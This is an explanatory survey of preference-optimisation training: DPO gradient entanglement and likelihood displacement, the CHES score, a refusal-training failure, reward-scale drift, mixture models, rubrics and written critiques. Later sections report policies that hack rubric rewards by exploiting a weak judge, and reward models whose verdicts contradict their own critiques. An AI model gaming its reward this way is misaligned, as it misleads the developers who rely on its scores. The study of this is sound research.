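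$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\Bigl(\mathrm{Var}(r)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r]-b\bigr)^2\Bigr)\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2,$$

while the squared length of the true gradient is at most $\mathrm{Var}(r)\,\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$. The offset $\mathbb{E}[r]-b$ adds only noise, whereas without reward variance there is no signal at all. The example with two equally likely responses shows the possible combinations:

| Scores of A and B after subtracting the baseline | Reward variance | Average gradient | Gradient variance |
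|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 27.6 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10.5 and 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 27.6 |
| 2 and −2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A real policy can produce far more than two responses, and some sampling noise remains even with the best baseline. That noise grows in proportion to the spread of the scores. A wider spread still speeds up learning at a fixed learning rate, and it makes the signal larger relative to anything that does not grow with the spread, such as the KL penalty or a fixed amount of scoring error.

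A developer can keep the useful spread by subtracting a baseline for each prompt, then dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch. For the two prompts with true variances of 1 and 0.01, this gives the second prompt's scoring errors a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.8 when each group is divided by its own standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports that training with its fractional rewards kept improving with this kind of batch-level scaling.

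## Training the policy directly on pairs

Each DPO gradient step directly changes how likely the policy is to write the two responses in a pair, but the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. Suppose both responses start with a log-probability of −50 under the policy and the reference model. Training could move the chosen response to −49 and the rejected one to −51, so that one becomes more likely and the other less likely. It could also make both more likely, at −45 and −47, or both much less likely, at −60 and −62. The gap is 2 in all three cases, so the DPO loss is the same.

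A pairwise gradient is a definite vector, and a small enough step against it widens the margin. Its direction is ambiguous in the sense that the step may raise or lower the probability of either text, depending on the network and the two texts. The loss does not favour any of these outcomes over the others.

### How one step changes each probability

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculate the change for a single pair. Write $a$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and $b$ for the gradient of the rejected one's. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $C(a-b)$, where $C=\eta\beta(1-\sigma(\hat m))$. To first order, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

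$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\bigl(\|a\|^2-\langle a,b\rangle\bigr),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\bigl(\langle a,b\rangle-\|b\|^2\bigr).$$

The gap between them grows by $C\|a-b\|^2$, which is never negative. Each response's change also depends on the other response's gradient, an effect that Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The size of the inner product decides the outcome:

| Inner product $\langle a,b\rangle$ | Chosen response | Rejected response |
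|---|---|---|
| Smaller than both $\|a\|^2$ and $\|b\|^2$ | Rises | Falls |
| Larger than $\|a\|^2$ | Falls | Falls further |
| Larger than $\|b\|^2$ | Rises further | Rises |

The inner product is at most the average of the two squared lengths, so it cannot exceed both. The worst combination, in which the chosen response falls and the rejected one rises, is therefore impossible to first order. With $C=0.01$, some example values are:

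| $\|a\|^2$ | $\|b\|^2$ | $\langle a,b\rangle$ | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +0.02 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +0.04 | +0.01 | 0.03 |

(The DPO margin is this gap, measured relative to the reference model and multiplied by $\beta$.)

The factor $C$ multiplies both changes, so at any given point in training a smaller learning rate would shrink the fall in the first row without turning it into a rise.

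Dividing by the lengths shows that the chosen response's probability falls when the cosine of the angle between the gradients exceeds $\|a\|/\|b\|$. In the first row, the cosine (0.83) exceeds the ratio (0.67). A cosine cannot exceed 1, so a pair can lower the probability of its own chosen response only if the rejected gradient is longer. Yuan and colleagues report that it often is. One likely reason is that a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses before DPO shortens their gradients, and DPO then lengthens the rejected gradients by making those responses less likely. The chosen response's probability could therefore rise at first and fall later. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) shows a run in which the chosen log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one falls throughout.

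Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, extend the calculation to losses that multiply the two gradients by different weights, $d_w$ and $d_l$. If the cosine $\rho$ is positive, the chosen response does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

$$\rho\,\frac{\|b\|}{\|a\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|b\|}{\|a\|}.$$

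DPO weights the two gradients equally, so its ratio is always . The permitted range in the table's first row, 1.25 to 1.8, excludes this value, while the range in the second row, 0.5 to 4.5, includes it. As the two gradients become parallel, the range shrinks to a single value. Chen and colleagues find that the cosine between the gradients is typically positive but below 1, so a suitable ratio usually exists. Several corrections to DPO work by changing the ratio.

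These formulas describe one pair and a small step. In a batch, the chosen log-probability of pair $i$ changes by approximately

$$\sum_j C_j\,\langle a_i,\;a_j-b_j\rangle,$$

where $C_j$ now includes the division by the batch size. The other pairs can outweigh the pair's own contribution. The Adam optimiser also rescales each parameter's update, which can change the sign of an inner product. The conditions are therefore a guide to what causes both probabilities to fall, and they cannot predict a full training run.

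### Similar responses and shared tokens

A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the inner product of two responses' gradients is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each response. When the same token appears in both responses after similar text, its two gradients are nearly parallel and add a large positive term. When the responses have different tokens at the same point, making one more likely tends to make the other less likely, so their term is usually negative. The gradients of two responses that share most of their words can therefore have a large inner product even though the gradients for the one word that matters point in opposite directions.

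The simplest case is a pair of one-token responses in a model where only the last layer is trainable. The model multiplies that layer's weights by a vector $h$, its internal representation of the prompt, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax. If the chosen token has probability $p_w$ and the rejected one $p_l$, the chosen log-probability changes by

$$C\,\|h\|^2\,(1-p_w+p_l),$$

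which is always positive. Yuan and colleagues prove this for a model that considers a fixed number of tokens equally likely.

They then take two responses that differ by one word in the middle. The probabilities of the words before it do not change, because their gradients are identical in both responses and cancel. The chosen word becomes more likely, but the words after it become less likely if the model gives them higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one.

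Suppose a shared word has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen word and 0.8 after the rejected one, with one alternative taking the rest. If training adjusts the softmax inputs directly, the shared word contributes $-0.02C$ to the change in the chosen log-probability. The differing word contributes $(1-p_w+p_l)\,C$, where $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected words. If both are 0.5, this contribution is $+C$, and more than 50 such shared words would have to follow before the total turned negative. If fine-tuning has already moved them to 0.95 and 0.05, the contribution is only $+0.1C$, and six shared words are enough. The calculation assumes that an update to the shared words after one option carries over fully to the other, so it is closer to a worst case.

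### Experiments on entanglement

Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B for one epoch on TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries. With DPO, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected summaries in the evaluation set tended to fall, even when a length penalty was added to the loss. Losses with an extra term that directly rewards the chosen summary's probability raised that probability, as the formula with unequal weights implies.

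A smaller experiment tests the role of shared words. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short statements, then trained it with DPO to prefer the right label over the wrong one. The datasets differed in how the response was phrased:

- a single word, "Positive" or "Negative"
- the word followed by "sentiment"
- the word followed by "sentiment based on my judgement"

The likelihood of the chosen response rose only in the single-word version. It fell in the other two, and fell further with the longer ending. The cosine between the gradients was negative for most of the single-word run and positive in the other two, and higher with the longer ending. In a fourth dataset, which had shared words on both sides of the label, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for some identical words had a cosine close to 1.

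The direction of these results supports the account based on shared words, but the condition failed an important test. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the measured gradients did not violate the condition in the two runs with shared endings, so the probability of each chosen response should have risen, but it did not. They suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose. Interference between prompts is another plausible cause. The dataset contains only two responses, and the one that is right for a cheerful statement is wrong for a gloomy one, so every pair pushes down the response that other pairs push up.

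### Where the lost probability goes

In likelihood displacement, the chosen and rejected responses both become less likely, so other responses must gain probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement benign if the responses that gain it are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

DPO's loss does not depend on how a policy distributes probability among responses outside the dataset, because it never evaluates them. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if a policy minimises the loss, it still does after its probabilities for all the dataset's responses shrink by the same factor, wherever the freed probability goes. Suppose the reference model gives responses A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C 0.2, and the data only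 compare A with B. If the loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B, then probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for A, B and C are optimal, and so are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which C is far worse than the other two and the reference model never produces it. The pairs come from the reference model, so they never include C, and a policy can get a lower DPO loss than the reference model while mostly writing C. The usual RLHF objective rules this out because its KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses and becomes infinite if the policy writes something that the reference model never would.

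In a real network, where the lost probability goes depends on the geometry of the model's representations. Razin and colleagues showed this using prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred one-word answers, then ran DPO on one prompt with a single pair. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts, and some of the answers that gained probability.

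| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
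| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

(The other spellings differ in capitalisation or in a leading space, which makes them separate tokens.)

When the model is trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the displacement is benign even when it is nearly total, but when the two answers have similar meanings, some of the probability moves to answers with the opposite meaning. These results also show that displacement doesn't require long responses or a large dataset. In an appendix, Razin and colleagues report similar results without the initial fine-tuning.

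The formula for one-token responses implies that the chosen token's probability must rise, but it holds only if the vector $h$ is frozen, and full training changes $h$ too. The model scores each token by the inner product of $h$ with that token's unembedding vector. DPO moves $h$ in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the score of any token whose unembedding points in that direction.

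In an invented one-dimensional example, "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. A pair that prefers "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $-1-(-2)=+1$, towards "Yes". If the probabilities start at 0.85 for "No", 0.10 for "Never" and 0.05 for "Yes", then after $h$ has moved by 2 they are 0.24, 0.004 and 0.76. The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

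Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland had offered another explanation, which they called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an unlikely response, that probability moves mostly to whatever was already most likely under the model. But their analysis holds $h$ fixed, and Razin and colleagues prove that in this case the upward push on the chosen token always keeps its probability from falling. Squeezing may influence where the probability goes, but it cannot by itself explain why the chosen response loses it.

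### The CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues treat the network's vector at every position, called a hidden embedding, as if it were directly trainable. Their analysis leads to a score for how strongly a pair should cause displacement. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

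$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The CHES score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the probability of the chosen response will fall. The exact expression gives each pair of positions its own coefficient between −2 and 2, but CHES sets them all to 1. Razin and colleagues justify this by observing that most of the coefficients are positive in real models. With this simplification, computing the score takes one forward pass over the dataset and no gradients.

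They tested the CHES score on three models and two datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. For each combination, they ranked all pairs by score, took a group of 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, the order of the groups by score exactly matched their order by displacement. The chosen responses lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained probability in the lowest-scoring one. Two other similarity measures did not predict displacement: the edit distance between the two responses, which counts the changes needed to turn one into the other, and the inner product of their final hidden embeddings.

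Response length may explain part of this success. Nearly all inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response raises the CHES score, and the rejected response does tend to be the longer one in high-scoring pairs. A longer rejected response also tends to have a larger gradient norm than the chosen one, and the chosen response's probability can fall when that happens. The test did not compare CHES with a simple difference in length, so it does not show how much CHES adds beyond length.

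### Refusal training and filtering

Displacement caused practical harm when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model produced two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other responses, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. Although the training aimed only to increase refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell similarly on test prompts.

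The models already refused most of these requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. From such pairs, as from a pair that prefers "No" over "Never", the model learns to prefer one wording of a refusal, and some of the probability moves to compliance. Training only on pairs with two refusals reduced the refusal rate, but so did training only on pairs with no refusals.

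DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it when Razin and colleagues trained only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but the rate fell again with larger shares. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the chosen response also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

The filter mainly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or both were compliant. A developer who already has a refusal classifier could get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one of each. CHES would be more valuable where no such classifier exists, but Razin and colleagues leave its effect on general instruction-following to future work.

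Similar pairs can still be useful for training. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) created such pairs by having GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own answers. The two responses in these pairs shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 18% in pairs from UltraFeedback. Of the four datasets they compared, the revised answers produced the best model. Its loss controlled each response's probability separately, which may have protected it from displacement. The result also fits the finding that edit distance is a poor predictor of displacement. A small edit can isolate the quality that a developer wants the model to learn, whereas two refusals may have no important difference.

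Displacement remains an active research problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses to zero, and *ACPO* (2026) addresses it in models that process images and text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference and proposes updating the model by comparing perturbed copies of it.

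### The quality of the sampled responses

The choice of responses also determines what DPO can learn. Kim and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins more of its comparisons than the current policy predicts, and less likely if it wins fewer. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should therefore become less likely if the policy's implicit rewards predict 80%. Their formula leaves out any effect that updating one response has on another.

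When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the formula predicts. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. After one step on a whole dataset, however, many chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to updates on one response affecting others with related meanings. The single-pair test shows that this effect exists, but the dataset test doesn't isolate it as the cause of the drop.

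Their remedy is better data. They started with a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model and trained three versions:

- The first used the original UltraFeedback pairs.
- For the second, they sampled new responses from the starting model and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the chosen response.
- The third continued from the second version, with new chosen responses sampled from it.

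The second version beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons, a small gain from one round. The third beat the first in 58.6%, but it also had an extra round of training, so better responses may not account for its whole advantage.

Kim and colleagues support this approach with a theoretical analysis of a linear model whose responses are numbers. Choosing the best of several samples raises an upper bound on the size of the gradient, although a higher bound does not guarantee a larger gradient. When the policy is far from the target, it also increases the curvature of the loss, which generally helps optimisation. Close to the target, the curvature is at most three quarters of what ordinary sampling gives.

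### When a falling chosen probability is harmless

The chosen response in a preference pair is better than the rejected one, but it may be worse than what the model being trained would write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10, trained on pairs in which the chosen response scores 8 and the rejected one 6. Making the chosen response more likely would make this model worse. This situation is common, since models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback.

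The ideal policy from the DPO derivation makes this precise. It gives a response a lower probability than the reference model does whenever

$$r(x,y)<\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses, weighted towards the best ones. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write three responses with rewards of 9, 8 and 6, and $\beta=1$. The threshold is 8.25. The ideal policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the one with a reward of 8 falls from 0.33 to 0.26 although it beats the one with a reward of 6.

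If the response with a reward of 9 had a reward of 5 instead, the ideal probability of the response with a reward of 8 would be 0.84, so its probability should rise sharply. The pair of 8 and 6 has the same label in both cases, so that label alone doesn't determine whether the probability of the chosen response should rise or fall, whatever pairwise loss is used. A developer also has to know how good the chosen responses are compared with the model's current responses.

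If the chosen responses are demonstrations from a stronger model or verified solutions to mathematics problems, their probability should not fall. Razin and colleagues note that few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement is catastrophic. When an open-ended request has many good answers, the probability of any one of them matters much less. DPO has improved many models' general instruction-following, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in that setting. Chen and colleagues, whose method aims to preserve the chosen response, also say that goal is not universally optimal.

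## Interpreting rewards and margins during training

Training software usually plots the loss, margin and average reward during a run. All three depend on conventions that the preference data do not determine, so very different changes in the model can produce the same curve.

### Scores for different prompts

Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the margins between them, so it changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 2, and two answers to a legal question score 7 and 6. If we subtract 5 from both legal scores, the model fits the comparisons equally well, but the better cooking answer now scores higher than the better legal one. The comparisons therefore can't show which of those two answers is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, accordingly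 describes a reward model as a proxy and not an absolute measuring device.

*Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that one linear constraint, such as setting the average strength to zero, makes the strengths unique only if the comparison graph is connected, meaning that chains of comparisons link all the items. Preference datasets normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the graph has a separate piece for each prompt, each with its own free constant. A neural network shares parameters between prompts, so its constants aren't entirely arbitrary, but the comparisons provide no test of them.

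The average reward over a batch therefore partly reflects which prompts are in the batch. To track progress, a developer can use a frozen reward model to score each checkpoint's responses to a fixed set of prompts. The constants are then the same at every checkpoint, so they cancel when one checkpoint's average reward is subtracted from another's.

A further convention can fix the constants. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) wanted to combine the scores of several reward models. Taking the median or minimum makes no sense if each model has its own constant, so they added a small penalty on the square of each pair's total score, which pulls the average score of every training pair towards zero. Since this applies whether both answers in a pair are excellent or terrible, the penalty makes scores comparable across reward models but not across prompts.

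DPO's implicit reward has a fixed zero point because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. A reward of zero means that a response is as likely under the policy as under the reference model. If all the reference model's answers to a prompt were equally excellent, the ideal policy would not change their probabilities, and their implicit rewards would all be zero.

### The scale and its drift

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that in a choice model with a temperature, multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. The Bradley–Terry loss fixes the temperature at 1, so the margin is the log-odds of the preference, and its size depends on how consistently the raters choose. If careful raters pick the better of two summaries 95% of the time and hurried raters pick it 75% of the time, the same difference in quality has a margin of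 2.9 in the careful raters' data and 1.1 in the hurried raters' data.

The reward scale can also drift within a run. Many datasets have one label per pair, so a large network can learn to rank every training pair correctly. Once it does, multiplying all the rewards by a number above 1 always lowers the training loss. Margins of 1, 2 and 4 give losses of 0.31, 0.13 and 0.02, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The final scale therefore depends on the learning rate, number of steps and regularisation.

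This drift shows up in the loss on held-out pairs. Suppose a model ranks 70% of them correctly and all its margins have the same size. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when that size is 0.85. If the margins grow to 4, accuracy is still 70%, but the loss doubles to 1.22. A developer can correct the inflation by dividing every score by a single number fitted on held-out pairs. The scale matters for the next stage because doubling the scores has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the KL coefficient $\beta$.

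In DPO the logged margin already includes $\beta$, so a margin of 1 corresponds to a change in log-probabilities ten times as large at $\beta=0.01$ as at $\beta=0.1$.

### Three movements with the same margin

Take a DPO run with $\beta=0.1$ and a pair whose chosen and rejected responses start with log-probabilities of −120 and −130.

| Movement | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Change in the chosen response's probability |
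|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −120 | −130 | 0 | 0.693 | – |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −112 | −142 | 2 | 0.127 | 3,000 times higher |
| Both rise | −95 | −125 | 2 | 0.127 | 70 billion times higher |
| Both fall | −150 | −180 | 2 | 0.127 | 10 trillion times lower |

The loss, margin and accuracy are identical after all three movements. If both scores fall in a separate reward model, the cause may be only a change in the prompt-specific constant, but in DPO the fall is likelihood displacement.

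A useful log therefore needs several quantities:

| Quantity | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities, separately | Which of the three movements is happening | Where any lost probability goes |
| Margin, with its spread across pairs | Whether the model separates the pairs or only a few extreme ones raise the average | Whether either response became more likely |
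| KL divergence from the reference model | How far the policy's own output has moved, including towards texts outside the dataset | Whether the new output is better |
| Length of newly sampled responses | Whether a higher reward comes with longer answers | Whether the extra length is useful |
| Accuracy and loss on held-out pairs | Overfitting, and inflated margins if the loss rises while accuracy stays flat | Reliability on responses unlike those in the dataset |

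The KL estimate has to use fresh samples from the policy. Averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the dataset's responses does not estimate the KL divergence. In the table, where both responses become less likely, that average is −40, but a KL divergence can never be negative.

Held-out accuracy is the most misleading metric, because reward models with nearly equal accuracy can rank responses differently. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy on held-out pairs was below one percentage point. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue. During reinforcement learning on summaries, their rankings of the policy's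 new responses diverged further, especially with a weak KL penalty. A developer can watch for this by using a second reward model, built on a different pretrained network, to score the policy's responses to a fixed sample of prompts. If scores rise only under the model used in training, the policy is probably exploiting that model's errors.

### One score for several reasons and groups

Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and choose the shorter of two responses 90% of the time, while the other 40% like detail and choose the longer one 90% of the time. Overall, the short response wins

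$$0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=58\%$$

of comparisons, which corresponds to a margin of 0.32. A population of nearly indifferent raters who each pick the short response 58% of the time would produce the same margin. A policy that pursues the resulting score hard enough will write short answers for everyone, including the 40% who dislike them.

Repeated labels from the same people would distinguish these cases. If each rater judged ten such pairs, a rater in the divided population would pick the short response about nine times or about once, while a rater in the indifferent population would usually pick it about six times.

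Raters may also choose out of habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of a choice as the difference in reward, multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default tendency. If 73% of raters choose response A, the log-odds are about 1. With attention set to 1, a reward difference of 1 explains this, but so does a reward difference of −1 combined with a default of 2 in favour of A, perhaps because A is longer. The paper proves that, with suitable defaults, any rewards can fit a given set of choice probabilities, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help identify the true rewards. But the proof allows a separate default for every pair, so a developer who can justify a simple rule, such as a constant bias towards length, can rule out many of the alternatives.

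### Mixture models and MoPLEx

A mixture model assumes that each ranking comes from one of $k$ groups and fits separate scores for each group. The usual procedure alternates between estimating which group produced each ranking and retraining each group's model on the rankings that group probably produced.

Short rankings may not contain enough information for this. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equally common groups, one ranking four responses A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. If each rater ranks only two or three of the responses, the data would be the same if the groups' rankings were A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D, because no single ranking shows whether people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. For Plackett–Luce models with $k$ groups, rankings of $m$ responses cannot guarantee a unique answer when $m\le2k-1$. Pairs are therefore too short even for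 two groups, and four groups need rankings of at least eight responses.

MoPLEx adds responses from the base model to each ranking, below all the rated ones. It then trains one adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each group. To save computation, it calculates exact scores for only a few responses and estimates the rest from gradients.

Li and colleagues tested it with Qwen-3-0.6B on UltraFeedback rankings by four criteria: helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They treated each criterion as a group and kept only data where the criteria disagreed. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of rankings to the right criterion, while three mixtures of Bradley–Terry models managed about 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It predicted 75.0% of pairwise orders correctly, compared with 63.3% for the best single-model baseline. Replacing the mixture with one model while keeping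 the extra responses gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from separating the groups. (The 43.7% average improvement in the paper's abstract is really the gain in percentage points on this dataset alone.)

The results on people's preferences are harder to interpret. On the Persona dataset, which has 12 demographic profiles and only pairwise comparisons, MoPLEx identified the right profile 57.1% of the time. But each comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a method can guess at most two different profiles for a given pair. If all 12 profiles had judged the same pairs equally often, no method could be right more than one time in six. The prompts or responses must therefore contain clues to the profile, and MoPLEx may be using those clues instead of differences in preference.

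### Attribute scores

A multi-attribute reward model gives separate scores for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. If the reward is a fixed weighted sum of these scores, each score's contribution to the reward can be calculated exactly. This breakdown does not explain why a response received its correctness score.

Many designs lack even that exact link. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a Bradley–Terry head and an attribute head together on the same network. In best-of-N selection on unfamiliar prompts, combining an ordinary reward model with a separately trained attribute model did worse than the ordinary model alone. Joint training avoided this drop in performance. The jointly trained Bradley–Terry head beat the baselines in best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, and averaging in the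 attribute scores added little.

The attribute scores therefore do not reduce accuracy in this design, but they do not explain the Bradley–Terry score, because they are not inputs to it. A theorem in the paper links the two heads only loosely, because a higher Bradley–Terry score raises a lower bound on the average attribute score, but the average itself may fall.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, tested a different way of breaking down the score. The score head is linear and its input is a sum of contributions from the layers' components, so each component has an exact share of the score. Nadaf compared these shares with the effect of swapping a component's activity between the preferred and the other response. Across about 695 pairs per model, the average rank correlation was −0.26 for the single-score Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, which has 19 attributes. Components with large shares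 were no more likely to have large causal effects, probably because later layers transform or duplicate their output. The ArmoRM result is less conclusive because the library's default direction for that model is a plain average of the 19 attributes, whereas the model itself weights them differently for each prompt. Neither analysis reduces the reward model's accuracy, since both leave the model unchanged.

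### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, which a judge model checks against each response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Dividing the weight of the criteria met by the total weight puts every prompt's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that misses only the important one gets $1.3/2=0.65$. The same score can still mean different levels of quality under an easy and a demanding rubric.

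Training on the readable sum worked somewhat worse than the best method, which was to give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating. That rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. On 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, a policy trained on these overall ratings scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings made without a rubric or reference answer.

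Such ratings depend partly on the numbers attached to a rubric's levels, not only on its wording. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed these numbers and converted the results back to the original scale, and the change affected every judge tested to some degree. Checking criteria one at a time also produces errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even with frontier models, and majority voting gave consistent but diminishing improvements.

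Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies trained on explicit rubric sums. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the reward from a panel of three stronger judges levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

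In medicine, the stronger judge checked answers against the rubric accurately, and the rubric determined the reward, but it was an incomplete and poor measure of quality. Panel members who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of content, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

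Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that doesn't require an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten responses per prompt, and measure how much less likely those responses become when the rubric is removed. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. Across four runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of that reward's peak. With the weak judge, the training reward didn't indicate when to stop.

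### Written critiques

Generative reward models write a critique before choosing a response. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split human explanations into separate reasons and counted how many of them a model's critique contained. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the reasons. In one example, o3-mini correctly chose the advertisement that kept to a 100-character limit, but gave none of the four human reasons. It praised the emoji and, without counting the characters, accepted a claim in the text that it was short enough.

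Training on verdicts alone made the critiques worse. The share of human reasons they recovered fell from 25% to 21%, and one-sided praise grew from 18% of the stated reasons to 62%. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded agreement with the human reasons, the critiques recovered 37% of them. The better critiques raised average accuracy on two benchmarks from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. A policy trained against this reward model scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0%.

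Agreement with human reasons doesn't prove that a model's written reasons led to its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts that contradicted its own critique.

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) checks this consistency without human explanations. Its method, DeCert, scores whether a critique's claims are valid, cover the important differences and support the verdict. When scoring support, it assumes the result least favourable to the verdict on anything the critique leaves open. If a critique clearly favours response A on correctness but ignores style, the verdict for A counts as supported only if A would still win with the worst possible result on style.

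With Qwen3-8B, training on these scores as well as on verdicts raised average accuracy from 60.9% to 64.1% and made judges more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped. The added consistency is encouraging because a verdict that depends on the order cannot rest only on the stated reasons. But DeCert tests whether the critique would justify the verdict, not whether it caused the verdict. A more direct test would correct the flaw that a critique cites and check whether the verdict changes.

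### Features of the preference data

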